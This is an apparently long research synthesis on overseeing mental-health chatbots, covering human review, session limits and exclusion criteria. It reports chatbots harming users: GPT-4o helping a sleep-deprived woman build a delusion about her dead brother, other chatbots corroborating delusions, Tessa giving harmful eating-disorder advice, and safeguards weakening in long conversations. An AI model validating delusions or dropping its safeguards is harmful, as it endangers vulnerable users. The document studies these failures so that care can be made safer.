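In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that some people were using ChatGPT and similar programs as "trip sitters", a term for sober companions who look after people on psychedelics. Chatbots appeal in this role because a professional is expensive, a friend may be asleep or disapproving, and a chatbot can remind a frightened person that the drug will wear off.

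A chatbot can't do much else that a monitor does. Johnson and colleagues worry about a distressed volunteer leaving the study site, and a chatbot can't see that happen or physically intervene. Its tendency to agree may also be most dangerous during a psychedelic session. Baker Donelson notes that consent forms for psychedelic trials must tell people that they will be more vulnerable and suggestible during sessions. A user in that state who types that they have discovered a secret mission needs a companion who won't encourage the belief.

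For someone who has already taken the drug alone, a chatbot that urges them to call a friend may still be better than nothing. This is the argument for open access applied to an extreme case, and it depends on how the particular model responds to people on the drug, which a good record with sober users wouldn't show.

### Three hypotheses about chatbots

Psychedelic research suggests some ideas about how to offer chatbots, but its own evidence isn't strong enough to establish them.

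One possibility is that human oversight makes chatbot use safer or more helpful. Because trouble with a chatbot can build over weeks, the analogy with psychedelic research supports having someone prepare the user and check in regularly, rather than watch every conversation live. But if screening accounts for most of the safety of psychedelic trials, even regular check-ins may add little. A trial could test this by giving everyone the same chatbot and randomly assigning only some of them a human contact.

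A psychedelic session ends when the drug wears off, and the patient can then sleep, recover their judgment and talk to other people. The case for session limits is that chatbot users may need the same break. If so, limits should help most when conversations are long and escalating, and do little for someone who logs on twice a week. Limits could do harm if they cut off a person in crisis, so a test would have to count those cases as well as total hours.

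Chatbots may also need indications and exclusions, and psychosis and mania are the most likely reasons to keep someone away from open-ended use. *Reconsidering evidence for psychedelic-induced psychosis* found that psychedelic trials exclude people with schizophrenia, psychosis or bipolar disorder mainly on the basis of case reports, which makes the precedent weaker than it looks. Caution made sense when a single dose might trigger a lasting illness, but as a result later trials produced almost no evidence about the people they excluded. People with these conditions already use ChatGPT, so chatbot researchers could avoid the same gap by following them without giving them anything new.

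## Supervision by people

A rule requiring "human oversight" of chatbots could mean that a counselor approves every reply, or that a doctor asks about the app once a month. These arrangements differ in which problems they catch and how quickly, and they differ greatly in cost. Most developers have provided neither. Only a few of the 21 generative chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed had a person overseeing conversations as they happened.

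### Four ways to oversee a chatbot

| | What it can catch | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading every message live** | Harmful replies and signs of danger, including hints that software would miss | Before the user sees the reply, or within minutes |
| **Review after the fact** | Bad advice, and patterns that build over many conversations | Hours to weeks |
| **Escalation on an alert** | Only what the software recognizes | Minutes, if someone is on duty |
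| **A clinician who prescribes the chatbot and checks progress** | Worsening symptoms, an unsuitable patient, or someone who has stopped using it | At the next appointment |

Having a person read the conversation live is the nearest equivalent to the two monitors at a psilocybin session. Trained counselors did this in the study of the chatbot VCounselor. But if a professional has to approve replies before the user sees them, as Vermont's new law requires for mental health advice, the user has to wait. A wait like that is hardly practical in a conversation at two in the morning, though it could work for weekly written feedback.

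Reviewing conversations afterward suits problems that can wait. Campellone reported a trial of a generative version of Woebot for the app's maker, Woebot Health. Staff checked the app's conversations and their notes on each session for adverse events. They recorded four cases of undesired behavior, including a message that endorsed being hungover, and no serious harm.

Two other chatbots, Clare and Emohaa, had human moderators who reviewed flagged content. But an alert is of limited use if the moderator can't reach the user. A clinic has its patients' phone numbers, while an open-access app may have only an email address.

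A clinician who prescribes a chatbot may never read its conversations but knows things the transcripts don't show, such as a change of medication. Clinicians oversaw Limbic Care in this way when the NHS added it to group CBT, and staff also monitored its conversations.

### What Therabot's staff did

Accounts of the Therabot trial differ on when staff read the chatbot's messages. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that a person reviewed every message before Therabot sent it. The Mental Elf, summarizing the published paper, says that staff checked replies after users had received them. The second account is more convincing because staff had to contact participants to correct bad replies, which they could have blocked if they had reviewed them first.

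Therabot also had an alert system, which Hepburn describes in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. If the safety classifier detected a risk, such as a user writing about not wanting to be here, a flashing button offered a direct connection to 911, the 988 crisis line or a text service. A staff member also called or texted the user to assess the danger. Therabot continued the conversation even if the user ignored the button and refused the call. Jacobson thought that cutting off someone who was still willing to talk could do serious harm. Some alerts were false alarms, set off by people who mentioned death but did not intend to harm themselves.

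Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, Therabot, such as when it gave medical advice. Users sent about 27,000 messages, so if Therabot replied once to each, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. The 15 safety interventions are more striking because the team had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis.

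These interventions probably don't account for most of the improvement in symptoms. Suppose that all 28 went to different people and that each lowered the person's PHQ-9 score by an extra 5 points, which is generous. The average across Therabot's 106 users would then fall by an extra

28 × 5 / 106 ≈ 1.3 points,

about a third of Therabot's 3.7-point advantage over the waitlist. Knowing that clinicians were watching might have helped the other users too, but the trial can't show by how much.

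The safety record depends much more on the staff. Without them, 13 inappropriate replies would have gone uncorrected, and nobody would have called the users who seemed to be in danger. The trial therefore tested Therabot with staff supervision, and a company that released the software alone would be offering something the trial did not test. Heinz similarly told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health" and that staff must be able to intervene, "possibly right away".

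### Guided and unguided online therapy

The best evidence on human support comes from an older treatment, online CBT. Patients work through a series of lessons and exercises, typically eight over about nine weeks. In the guided version, a person also helps them with the content, usually by message or phone, while patients in the unguided version get only automated reminders and technical help.

Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, combined individual records from 8,107 people in 36 trials:

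| | Guided | Unguided |
|---|---|---|
| Extra improvement over a waitlist (PHQ-9) | 3.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Extra improvement over usual care (PHQ-9) | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Average share of sessions completed | 76% | 54% |
| People whose symptoms at least halved | 48% | 37% |

Guidance added an average of 0.8 points, so most of the benefit over a waitlist came from the program. People who started with a PHQ-9 score of 5 to 9 got little or nothing extra from guidance, but among those who started at 15 to 19, symptoms halved in 55 percent with guidance and 40 percent without. A service with few staff could therefore reserve guidance for people who score 10 or more.

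By six months, the guided and unguided groups no longer differed. Guidance may speed up recovery without changing the eventual outcome, although only eight trials followed patients that long. The people providing guidance were often students or trained laypeople, and the analysis found no strong evidence that licensed therapists got better results.

Support seems to work partly by keeping people in treatment. *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* (2021), an analysis of 76 trials, found that adding human and automated encouragement together cut the odds of dropping out by about two-thirds. The encouragement may not have to continue throughout treatment. *Enhancing Engagement, Practice Integration, and Skill Learning in Mobile Technology–Delivered Interventions* (2025), a trial with depressed students, found that a single 90-minute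 in-person orientation increased their use of a mindfulness app. Adding a peer support group didn't significantly increase use further.

The value of guidance also varies by condition. In *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders*, guided self-help had a small advantage, with an effect size of 0.26 across 12 direct comparisons. *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and somatic conditions* reports that for chronic pain the effect size was 0.38 with guidance and 0.16 without, but for insomnia it was 0.71 with guidance and 0.78 without. The guided and unguided figures may come from different trials, so the insomnia result doesn't show that guidance is harmful.

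### Whether this applies to chatbots

A human supporter in online therapy may help patients use the software, keep going, and apply what they learn, according to *Does human support add value to persuasive design-based digital mental health interventions?*. A chatbot can already do some of this, such as sending reminders and explaining an exercise in different words, so a human supporter might add less to a chatbot than to a set of online lessons. But a chatbot can't make users feel that a person expects them to do their homework.

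Safety monitoring also differs from guidance. A supporter writes to every patient about their progress, while a monitor contacts only those who seem to be in trouble. The 0.8-point gain is therefore evidence for guiding chatbot users, but not for monitoring their conversations.

Direct evidence from chatbots is weak. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 randomized trials and found no sign that human assistance improved results. But only 4 of their 19 comparisons involved human assistance, and even a session introducing the chatbot counted. Two of the trials with assistance used chatbots to help Chinese students practice speaking English. Zhang and colleagues classed Therabot as self-guided, even though staff read its conversations.

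In the Swedish trial reported in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) gave 220 adults a nine-week online program and put 43 on a waitlist. Some participants in the program got weekly written feedback from a therapist, some got feedback from an OpenAI language model instead, and 44 got none. People in the program ended up much less anxious than those on the waitlist, with an effect size of 1.23.

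Feedback from therapists and feedback from an AI had no detectably different effect. On a 68-point scale of social anxiety, people with therapist feedback did 1.15 points better than people with AI feedback, but the confidence interval ran from 3.62 points in favor of the AI to 5.91 points in favor of the therapists. People without feedback did about as well as those who got it. But the trial stopped early, and only 20 of the 44 people without feedback completed the final questionnaire, so feedback could still have a worthwhile effect.

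A psychologist read every AI message in that trial before the patient did, and changed none of them. The 88 participants each received about one message a week, at most about 800 in total. The model may have written good feedback every time, or the psychologist may have grown used to approving it. Researchers could find out which by planting a few errors and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

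### The cost of reviewing conversations

Suppose a service has one million users who each have five conversations a week. Its software flags 4 percent of conversations, the share that a language model flagged in the Ash audit, and a person takes ten minutes to review each one. The weekly workload is

1,000,000 × 5 × 0.04 = 200,000 reviews

200,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 33,000 staff hours.

The service needs about 1,100 reviewers if each can read for 30 hours a week. Reading all five million conversations would take 25 times as many, and Olisaeloka and colleagues think manual review of every interaction is unlikely to scale. Coaching takes more staff time than reviewing alerts. Hlynsson and colleagues put guided therapy at about 20 minutes of a therapist's time per patient per week, while the alerts in this example take 2 minutes per user.

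The service could save money by making its software flag less, but it would then miss more people in danger. Suppose that 25,000 of the five million conversations involve a serious risk. With invented detection rates, three settings might compare as follows:

| Share flagged | Risks caught | Risks missed | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,000 | 10,000 | 8,300 |
| 4% | 22,500 | 2,500 | 33,000 |
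| 10% | 24,500 | 500 | 83,000 |

Moving from 1 to 4 percent takes a little over 3 staff hours for each additional risk caught, while moving from 4 to 10 percent takes 25. Even 25 hours might be justified if reviewers can prevent a suicide, but staff could instead spend that time on coaching or on treating people on a waiting list.

Better software would improve every figure in the table. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke) describes a separate monitor, built on GPT-5, that reads a whole conversation and checks for eight kinds of risk. In a test on 100 conversations written by clinicians, it detected between 55 and 100 percent of cases, depending on the kind of risk, and was particularly accurate on users' self-harm. It rarely raised a false alarm, but even a monitor that cleared 97 percent of safe conversations would wrongly flag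 about 150,000 a week in this example.

### Loosening supervision in stages

A service can start with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in *Becker's Hospital Review*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

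Therapy is harder to supervise this way. An acne prescription is a single decision that a physician can check quickly, while a therapy chatbot may send one patient hundreds of replies. A mental health version might look like this:

- For the first 100 patients, clinicians read every conversation the same day and respond to alerts immediately.
- Up to the 500th patient, staff still respond to alerts immediately but read the other conversations within a week.
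- After that, staff respond to alerts, read a weekly sample and follow up anyone whose questionnaire scores get worse.

Each stage should also last long enough for slow-developing problems, such as dependence, to appear. If the underlying model is replaced, the service should return to an earlier stage.

Passing these stages would rule out common failures but not rare ones. If none of the first 100 patients came to serious harm, the true risk could still be about 3 percent. After 500 patients without serious harm, the risk could still be 0.6 percent, which would mean serious harm to 6,000 people in a service with a million users.

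A random weekly sample would also find few of the cases the software misses. At the 4 percent setting, about 1 in 1,900 unflagged conversations involves a serious risk, so a sample of 1,000 would contain none in about six weeks out of ten. Reviewers would learn more by also reading conversations the software almost flagged.

### Privacy and candor

Some people confide in a chatbot because no person is reading. Jacobson told Hepburn that Therabot's users felt they could "let their guards down" because they knew they wouldn't be judged. But clinicians were reading the conversations, and participants presumably knew this from agreeing to take part. Some still disclosed thoughts serious enough for staff to call them. Monitoring evidently doesn't stop everyone from confiding, but the trial can't show what its participants held back or how many people stayed away because of the monitoring.

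Before the Swedish trial began, about half the participants said they preferred feedback from a therapist, 37 percent had no preference and 13 percent preferred AI. The question did not cover who reads the patient's messages, and all the participants had volunteered for a treatment in which a therapist might both read the messages and write the feedback. People who avoid therapists would probably be less comfortable with a human reader.

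If monitoring makes people less open, it could miss some of those it is meant to protect. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 suicidal users would tell an unmonitored chatbot that they are suicidal, and it would urge them to call a crisis line. If they knew that staff might read their messages, perhaps only 400 would tell it, and staff would reach 360 of those. Whether monitoring is better then depends on how much a call from a person adds to the chatbot's reply, and on what happens to the 200 who would no longer tell it.

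False alarms expose private conversations to reviewers, as well as costing money. At the 4 percent setting, reviewers would read 177,500 conversations a week that involved no serious risk. Removing names gives limited protection because, as Heinz told Valley News, the details people reveal can still identify them. In the Therabot study, only approved researchers could see conversations, and the team didn't use them to train the chatbot. A larger service could show reviewers just the flagged passage and reveal the user's identity only if they decided to contact the user. But a short passage may not show whether the user is suicidal or writing fiction.

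No published study seems to have examined how monitoring affects what people tell a chatbot. A service could test this by randomly assigning new users to two groups, with staff reading all conversations in one and only flagged conversations in the other, and telling users which applies to them. Researchers would then compare what users told the chatbot with what they reported in a confidential questionnaire, and count how many in each group left as soon as they were told.

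## Limits on session length and frequency

Software can apply a time limit to every user at almost no cost, while reviewing conversations takes staff. A limit might help because a model's replies can get worse as a conversation grows, or because the user becomes tired, isolated or dependent. These problems need different remedies, since starting a new chat might improve the replies but wouldn't give a tired user time away from the chatbot to sleep.

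There is fairly good evidence that chatbots' safeguards have weakened in long conversations. The evidence that spending more time with a chatbot worsens people's mental health is much weaker, and no one seems to have measured whether current limits help.

### How the model's replies change

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. A company has little reason to invent a fault like this, though OpenAI didn't say how often it happened.

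The fault is plausible because the developer's instructions stay the same length as the conversation grows, so they may have less influence on each reply.

Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations it had chosen because models were likely to fail in them. If that holds in ordinary use, this reason for limiting sessions is weaker. But OpenAI showed results only for users asking how to harm themselves, and those requests are easier to recognize than a delusion that the model's replies have gradually come to support.

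Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested how earlier conversation affects replies to a growing risk of suicide. They wrote eight scripts in which a fictional user sends five messages, starting with vague distress and ending in immediate danger. Experts decided the latest point in each script at which a chatbot should direct the user to suitable help from people. The researchers then gave the scripts to ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant Doubao in three ways:

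| How the chatbot got the messages | Suitable help in time |
|---|---|
| Each message alone in a new chat | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| All messages so far, together in a new chat | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| One message after another in an ordinary chat | 12 of 24 (50%) |

In the ordinary chat, the chatbots often failed to connect the signs, even though they received the same messages as when they got them all at once. The gap was very large for Doubao, smaller and uncertain for Gemini, and absent for ChatGPT. When the researchers presented the messages together, they also told the chatbots to consider all the information, which may explain the better result. The study used only five messages, so it can't show what happens after two hours.

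It does suggest a problem with forcing users to start again. Chatbots that saw only the latest message did no better than those in an ordinary chat. A new chat removes the model's earlier agreement, but it can also remove the warning signs. OpenAI introduced safety notes in 2026 to carry those signs into later chats. It reports that safe responses across separate conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 39 percent, but again doesn't give the starting rate.

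Remembering more of a conversation can also lead chatbots to raise more false alarms. Liu and colleagues also wrote four scripts about severe distress without suicidal thoughts. The chatbots wrongly identified a suicide risk in 12 percent of replies when they received one message at a time, and in 22 percent when they received the messages together.

### How the user changes

Someone who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning loses sleep, and lost sleep can bring on mania in people with bipolar disorder. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has been awake for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responded with curiosity could reinforce the belief, and although a better reply would help, this person mainly needs sleep.

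Dependence usually takes longer to develop. Many of the people Vecchione and colleagues followed didn't notice their use becoming more personal. One participant realized it only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Those who noticed rarely stopped, which suggests that reminders alone may not be enough to limit use.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be 1.5 million people out of a billion. The figure has the same weaknesses as the company's estimate of suicidal planning.

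### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers asked each participant to use it for at least five minutes a day.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to discuss assigned personal topics, assigned impersonal topics or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (use that a person has trouble controlling).

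The kind of conversation made a modest difference. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, but they tended to be less dependent on the chatbot and to have less problematic use. Voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but that advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the study, whichever version they used. This is the result most relevant to session limits, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum. ChatGPT may have made heavy users lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Comparing people who were equally lonely at the start wouldn't fully solve this, because someone whose relationship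 ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

The trial also had no group that stayed away from chatbots, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT is worse than not using it. It included little of the heavy use that worries clinicians most. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the results are very weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for six hours a night.

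### Trials that varied use

A few later studies come closer to varying the amount of use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social lives. But with groups of about 90, the trial could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.4 or larger, so it could have missed a small harm or benefit.

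*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a much larger experiment that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. The experiment found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier, even if they enjoy the conversation. The two results are compatible if the effect is small.

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) compared 89 active users of AI tools with a group that had only baseline use. Active use increased people's attachment to the AI and their sense that it supported them emotionally. Attachment could be an early sign of dependence, but Therabot's developers regard a bond with the chatbot as part of how treatment works.

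The effect of a limit also depends on what people do with the time it frees. Li, Folk and colleagues compared texting a highly supportive chatbot with texting a randomly chosen human peer, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only texting the human significantly reduced students' loneliness, 404 Media reports. A limit might therefore help a student who turns to a classmate instead, but not one who switches to another app.

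404 Media also describes a study by the same laboratory that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People who increased their chatbot use tended to feel a little more isolated later, and people who felt more isolated tended to increase their chatbot use by a similar amount. If both effects are real, each could reinforce the other, and a limit might slow the cycle. The study didn't limit anyone's use, so it couldn't test this. Researchers would have to recruit people who already talk to chatbots for hours and assign some of them to a cap or a reminder. No published trial seems to have done so.

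### How much use treatment needs

A limit could also do harm by giving people too little treatment. Therabot's users averaged 6.2 hours over eight weeks, which is

6.2 × 60 / 56 ≈ 6.6 minutes a day.

Users opened the chatbot on about 24 days, for roughly 15 minutes each time. A cap of one or two hours a day would hardly have affected the typical user, but a cap of ten minutes might have cut off many sessions partway through an exercise.

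Therabot users also averaged about as many minutes a day as the ChatGPT users in the OpenAI and MIT trial, so minutes alone can't distinguish a course of therapy from the start of dependence. More time doesn't reliably bring more benefit either, as the trial comparing Limbic Care with a workbook showed.

In trials, too little use is a more common problem than too much. Most ChatMind users in Kuta's trial missed some of their assigned sessions, and people in unguided online CBT completed only about half of theirs. For a clinic, a schedule is therefore more useful than a cap, because it sets a minimum amount of use as well as an end date. Three 20-minute sessions a week for eight weeks would come to eight hours, a little more than the Therabot average. The clinic could then decide with the patient whether to continue.

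### Limits in law and in products

Most existing limits are reminders that a user can ignore:

| | Who is covered | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Known minors using companion chatbots | At least every three hours | Reminder to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human |
| **New York** | All users of AI companions | At the start, then at least every three hours | Notice that the user isn't talking to a human |
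| **China** | Users of services that offer ongoing emotional interaction | Every two hours of continuous use | Reminder of how long they have used it |
| **China, for minors** | Minors using those services | Varies | Time limits in a special "minor mode" |
| **ChatGPT** | All users | During long sessions | Suggestion to take a break |

California's law, SB 243, makes the break reminder a default setting, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. An earlier draft would have reminded users of all ages every three hours that the chatbot was artificial. The draft would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging more use, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Unlike a reminder, that requirement would have addressed why people keep using the chatbot.

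New York's notice, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), doesn't mention taking a break. Bores, a lawmaker quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, hopes that interrupting people will keep some of them from becoming attached to the software. This may work for someone who has started to forget what they are talking to, but Vecchione's participants knew what they were talking to and kept talking.

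The law also doesn't define when one interaction ends and another begins, as Mondaq points out. Someone who talks for two hours and fifty minutes, takes a short break and comes back might start a new three-hour period. A person who has twelve 20-minute conversations a day spends four hours with the chatbot and may never see a mid-session reminder.

China's rules took effect in July 2026. Legal summaries differ on who must get the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties toward users who show signs of dependence, while Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes it as applying to everyone. Providers must also let users leave easily and must not prolong a conversation to stop them from leaving. The rules exempt work assistants and question-answering services,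 although users can come to confide in those too.

Only the Chinese rules for minors set time limits, and young people can get around them. Just Security reports that they can register with an adult's identity number, and that one large companion app, Maoxiang, may identify minors simply by asking.

OpenAI introduced break reminders for ChatGPT in August 2025 (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*). The reminder is a small window that reads "is this a good time for a break?" and has a "Keep chatting" button. The company says it doesn't aim to hold people's attention, but it also says it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It therefore has more incentive to accept shorter sessions than to discourage frequent use. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't specify how long a session must last before the reminder appears.

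Two or three hours is also a high threshold. In a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions described in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, more than 90 percent said their sessions lasted less than an hour, so most of them would never see a two-hour reminder. A threshold this high is reasonable if the aim is to reach only extreme users, but it won't do much about a habit of shorter daily conversations.

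None of these governments or companies appears to have published evidence on whether its reminders change how long people talk or how they feel. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Those counts won't show whether anyone took a break. OpenAI could test its reminder much sooner by showing it to a random half of users in long sessions and comparing how soon each group stops and whether they come back later that night.

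### When a limit falls during a crisis

The main objection to a hard cap is that it could cut off someone who is thinking about suicide. Liu and colleagues count abruptly ending a conversation without a safe alternative as a major safety error. The people most likely to reach a cap may also have nobody else to talk to.

Software could lift the cap when it detects a crisis, but it would miss some. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million sessions a year reach a two-hour cap, that 2 percent of them involve a suicidal user, and that the software recognizes 90 percent of these. The cap would still end

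1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2,000

conversations with suicidal people. Some users might also learn to mention suicide to get more time. A reminder avoids the cut-off, although a person describing suicidal thoughts could still take a cheerful suggestion to have a break as a rejection.

But letting a conversation run on has its own risk, because OpenAI found that its safeguards could fail in long conversations about suicide. A service could keep the conversation open but switch models. OpenAI already moves some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. This could correct the replies without taking away the user's only company, though it wouldn't help someone who needs sleep.

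A better design for a crisis is a handover, in which the chatbot keeps talking to the user until a person takes over. It might offer to connect the user to a crisis line, stay in the conversation while the call goes through and, if the user agrees, pass on a short summary so they don't have to repeat themselves. In 2025, OpenAI said it was considering a network of licensed professionals people could reach through ChatGPT. Its later Trusted Contact feature does less, because the friend it messages may be asleep. China's rules require companies to contact a guardian or emergency contact when they detect a threat to life, which could bring help quickly but could also alert a relative the user fears.

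Handing a user over to a person works only if someone is available to answer, so it brings back the staffing costs that made time limits attractive. But most long sessions aren't emergencies, and in those the chatbot could suggest stopping for the night and offer to continue in the morning. Until a trial shows that hard caps prevent more harm than they cause, suggesting a break is a safer default for adults than locking them out.

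## Indications and exclusions

A time limit applies equally to all users, but a conversation that helps one person with mild depression may harm another who is becoming manic. Drug labels address this problem by listing the conditions a drug treats and the people who shouldn't take it. For chatbots, trials support one fairly clear indication, mild to moderate depression in adults. Exclusions are harder to set because researchers have kept the people at greatest risk out of their trials. Many people whose psychosis gets worse during chatbot use had no previous history of psychosis, so asking about past illness would not identify them.

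### Conditions with and without evidence of benefit

The evidence is strongest for depression, at least for people who would otherwise be waiting for treatment. Therabot's users began with PHQ-9 scores of about 15.5, just inside the moderately severe range, and Limbic Care's users began with scores of about 10. Results for anxiety are less consistent. Therabot and Kai reduced it more than a waitlist did, but Woebot reduced it no more than an e-book did.

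The evidence on chatbots for eating disorders is early. Heinz and colleagues' trial of Therabot included people at high risk of an eating disorder as one of its three groups, and their worries about weight eased more than those of people on the waitlist. One trial of people at risk doesn't show that a chatbot can treat someone who is already dangerously thin. A specialist design doesn't guarantee safety either, since Tessa, an earlier chatbot for preventing eating disorders, gave users harmful advice, as Barron notes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection.

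Kai did no better at reducing post-traumatic stress than waiting did. None of the trials of Woebot, Therabot, Kai, Limbic Care or Wysa was designed to test treatment for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The meta-analysis *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* also excludes people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic or bipolar disorders.

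Obsessive-compulsive disorder calls for particular care because the usual treatment teaches patients to resist asking for reassurance, which a chatbot will give as often as they ask. A chatbot that declined to give reassurance might help, but this is a guess until a trial tests it.

### Whom the trials exclude

The table compares the exclusions in three kinds of trial. The first column comes from the Therabot trial's registration, listed in Veeva's *chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. The second comes from Veeva's *therapy and tech study*, a trial in which 204 people in therapy either add a chatbot like ChatGPT or continue as usual. The third comes from *Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy in Psychiatry*, a 2026 review.

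| | Therabot | ChatGPT alongside therapy | Psilocybin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis** | Active psychosis | Any past diagnosis of schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder | Personal or close family history |
| **Bipolar disorder** | Bipolar I or II | Any past diagnosis | Personal or close family history of bipolar I |
| **Suicidality** | Active suicidality | Any past hospitalization for it | Active thoughts with a plan or intent |
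| **Other** | Under 18 | None listed | Serious heart disease, uncontrolled blood pressure, most substance use disorders |

The exclusion lists all include psychosis, bipolar disorder and suicidality, but they differ on whether a personal or family history counts. Someone who had a psychotic episode ten years ago, or someone with depression whose mother has schizophrenia, might have qualified for Therabot but not for psilocybin.

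Chatbot services shouldn't copy psychedelic research's rule of excluding people based on family history without better evidence. Psychedelic researchers increasingly doubt the rule, particularly for bipolar disorder, and some want to grade people by risk instead of excluding them outright.

### A first psychotic episode

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but no previous psychosis or mania. She took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant. She worked in medicine and understood how language models function.

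After losing a lot of sleep while on call, a woman started using GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing it to "unlock" information about him. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". It told her "You're not crazy" as she became more convinced.

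Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and gave her an antipsychotic. Her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days. Three months later, after she had started using ChatGPT again, the delusions returned and she needed another three days in hospital.

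This looks like the informal test doctors use for a drug's side effects, in which they stop the drug, see whether the symptom goes away, and suspect the drug if the symptom returns with it. But the test works only if nothing else changes, and in this case nearly everything did:

| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Antipsychotic** | Not taking it | Taking it | Stopped |
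| **Stimulant** | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| **Antidepressant** | Taking it | Tapering off | Taking it again |
| **Sleep** | Very little | Medication to help | Little, after air travel |
| **ChatGPT** | Heavy use | Probably none | Heavy use |

Any of the factors in the table could explain the relapse, alone or together. By then ChatGPT had also moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say that the second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which makes it a less likely cause of the relapse. In the first episode, however, the chat logs show ChatGPT helping to build the belief, whatever else had made her vulnerable.

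She would probably have passed the screening for psychosis and bipolar disorder in all three kinds of trial. She had no history of either, and the only family history the report gives is of anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Her most obvious risks were temporary: she was grieving, was taking a stimulant and had barely slept. In psychedelic research, these would count as part of her "set", or state of mind, that night. A chatbot that asked about sleep during the conversation might have picked up more of this risk than a sign-up form.

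The chatbot's role is just as hard to isolate in other cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which suggested that she had supernatural powers. She reached hospital with delusions and hallucinations, but also with a fever, confusion and total insomnia, so a physical illness could have been responsible. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians judged that a chatbot had reinforced the patient's beliefs but was not the main cause.

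### Patient records and chat logs

The largest study of patient records is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee since December 2022. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, whose psychosis seemed to have worsened with chatbot use.

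In 18 of the 28 cases, the reviewers thought the chatbot had amplified symptoms the patient already had. In only 3 did it seem to have triggered symptoms in someone previously healthy. This suggests that chatbots worsen psychosis more often than they cause it, although the reviewers worked from clinicians' notes and used unvalidated categories.

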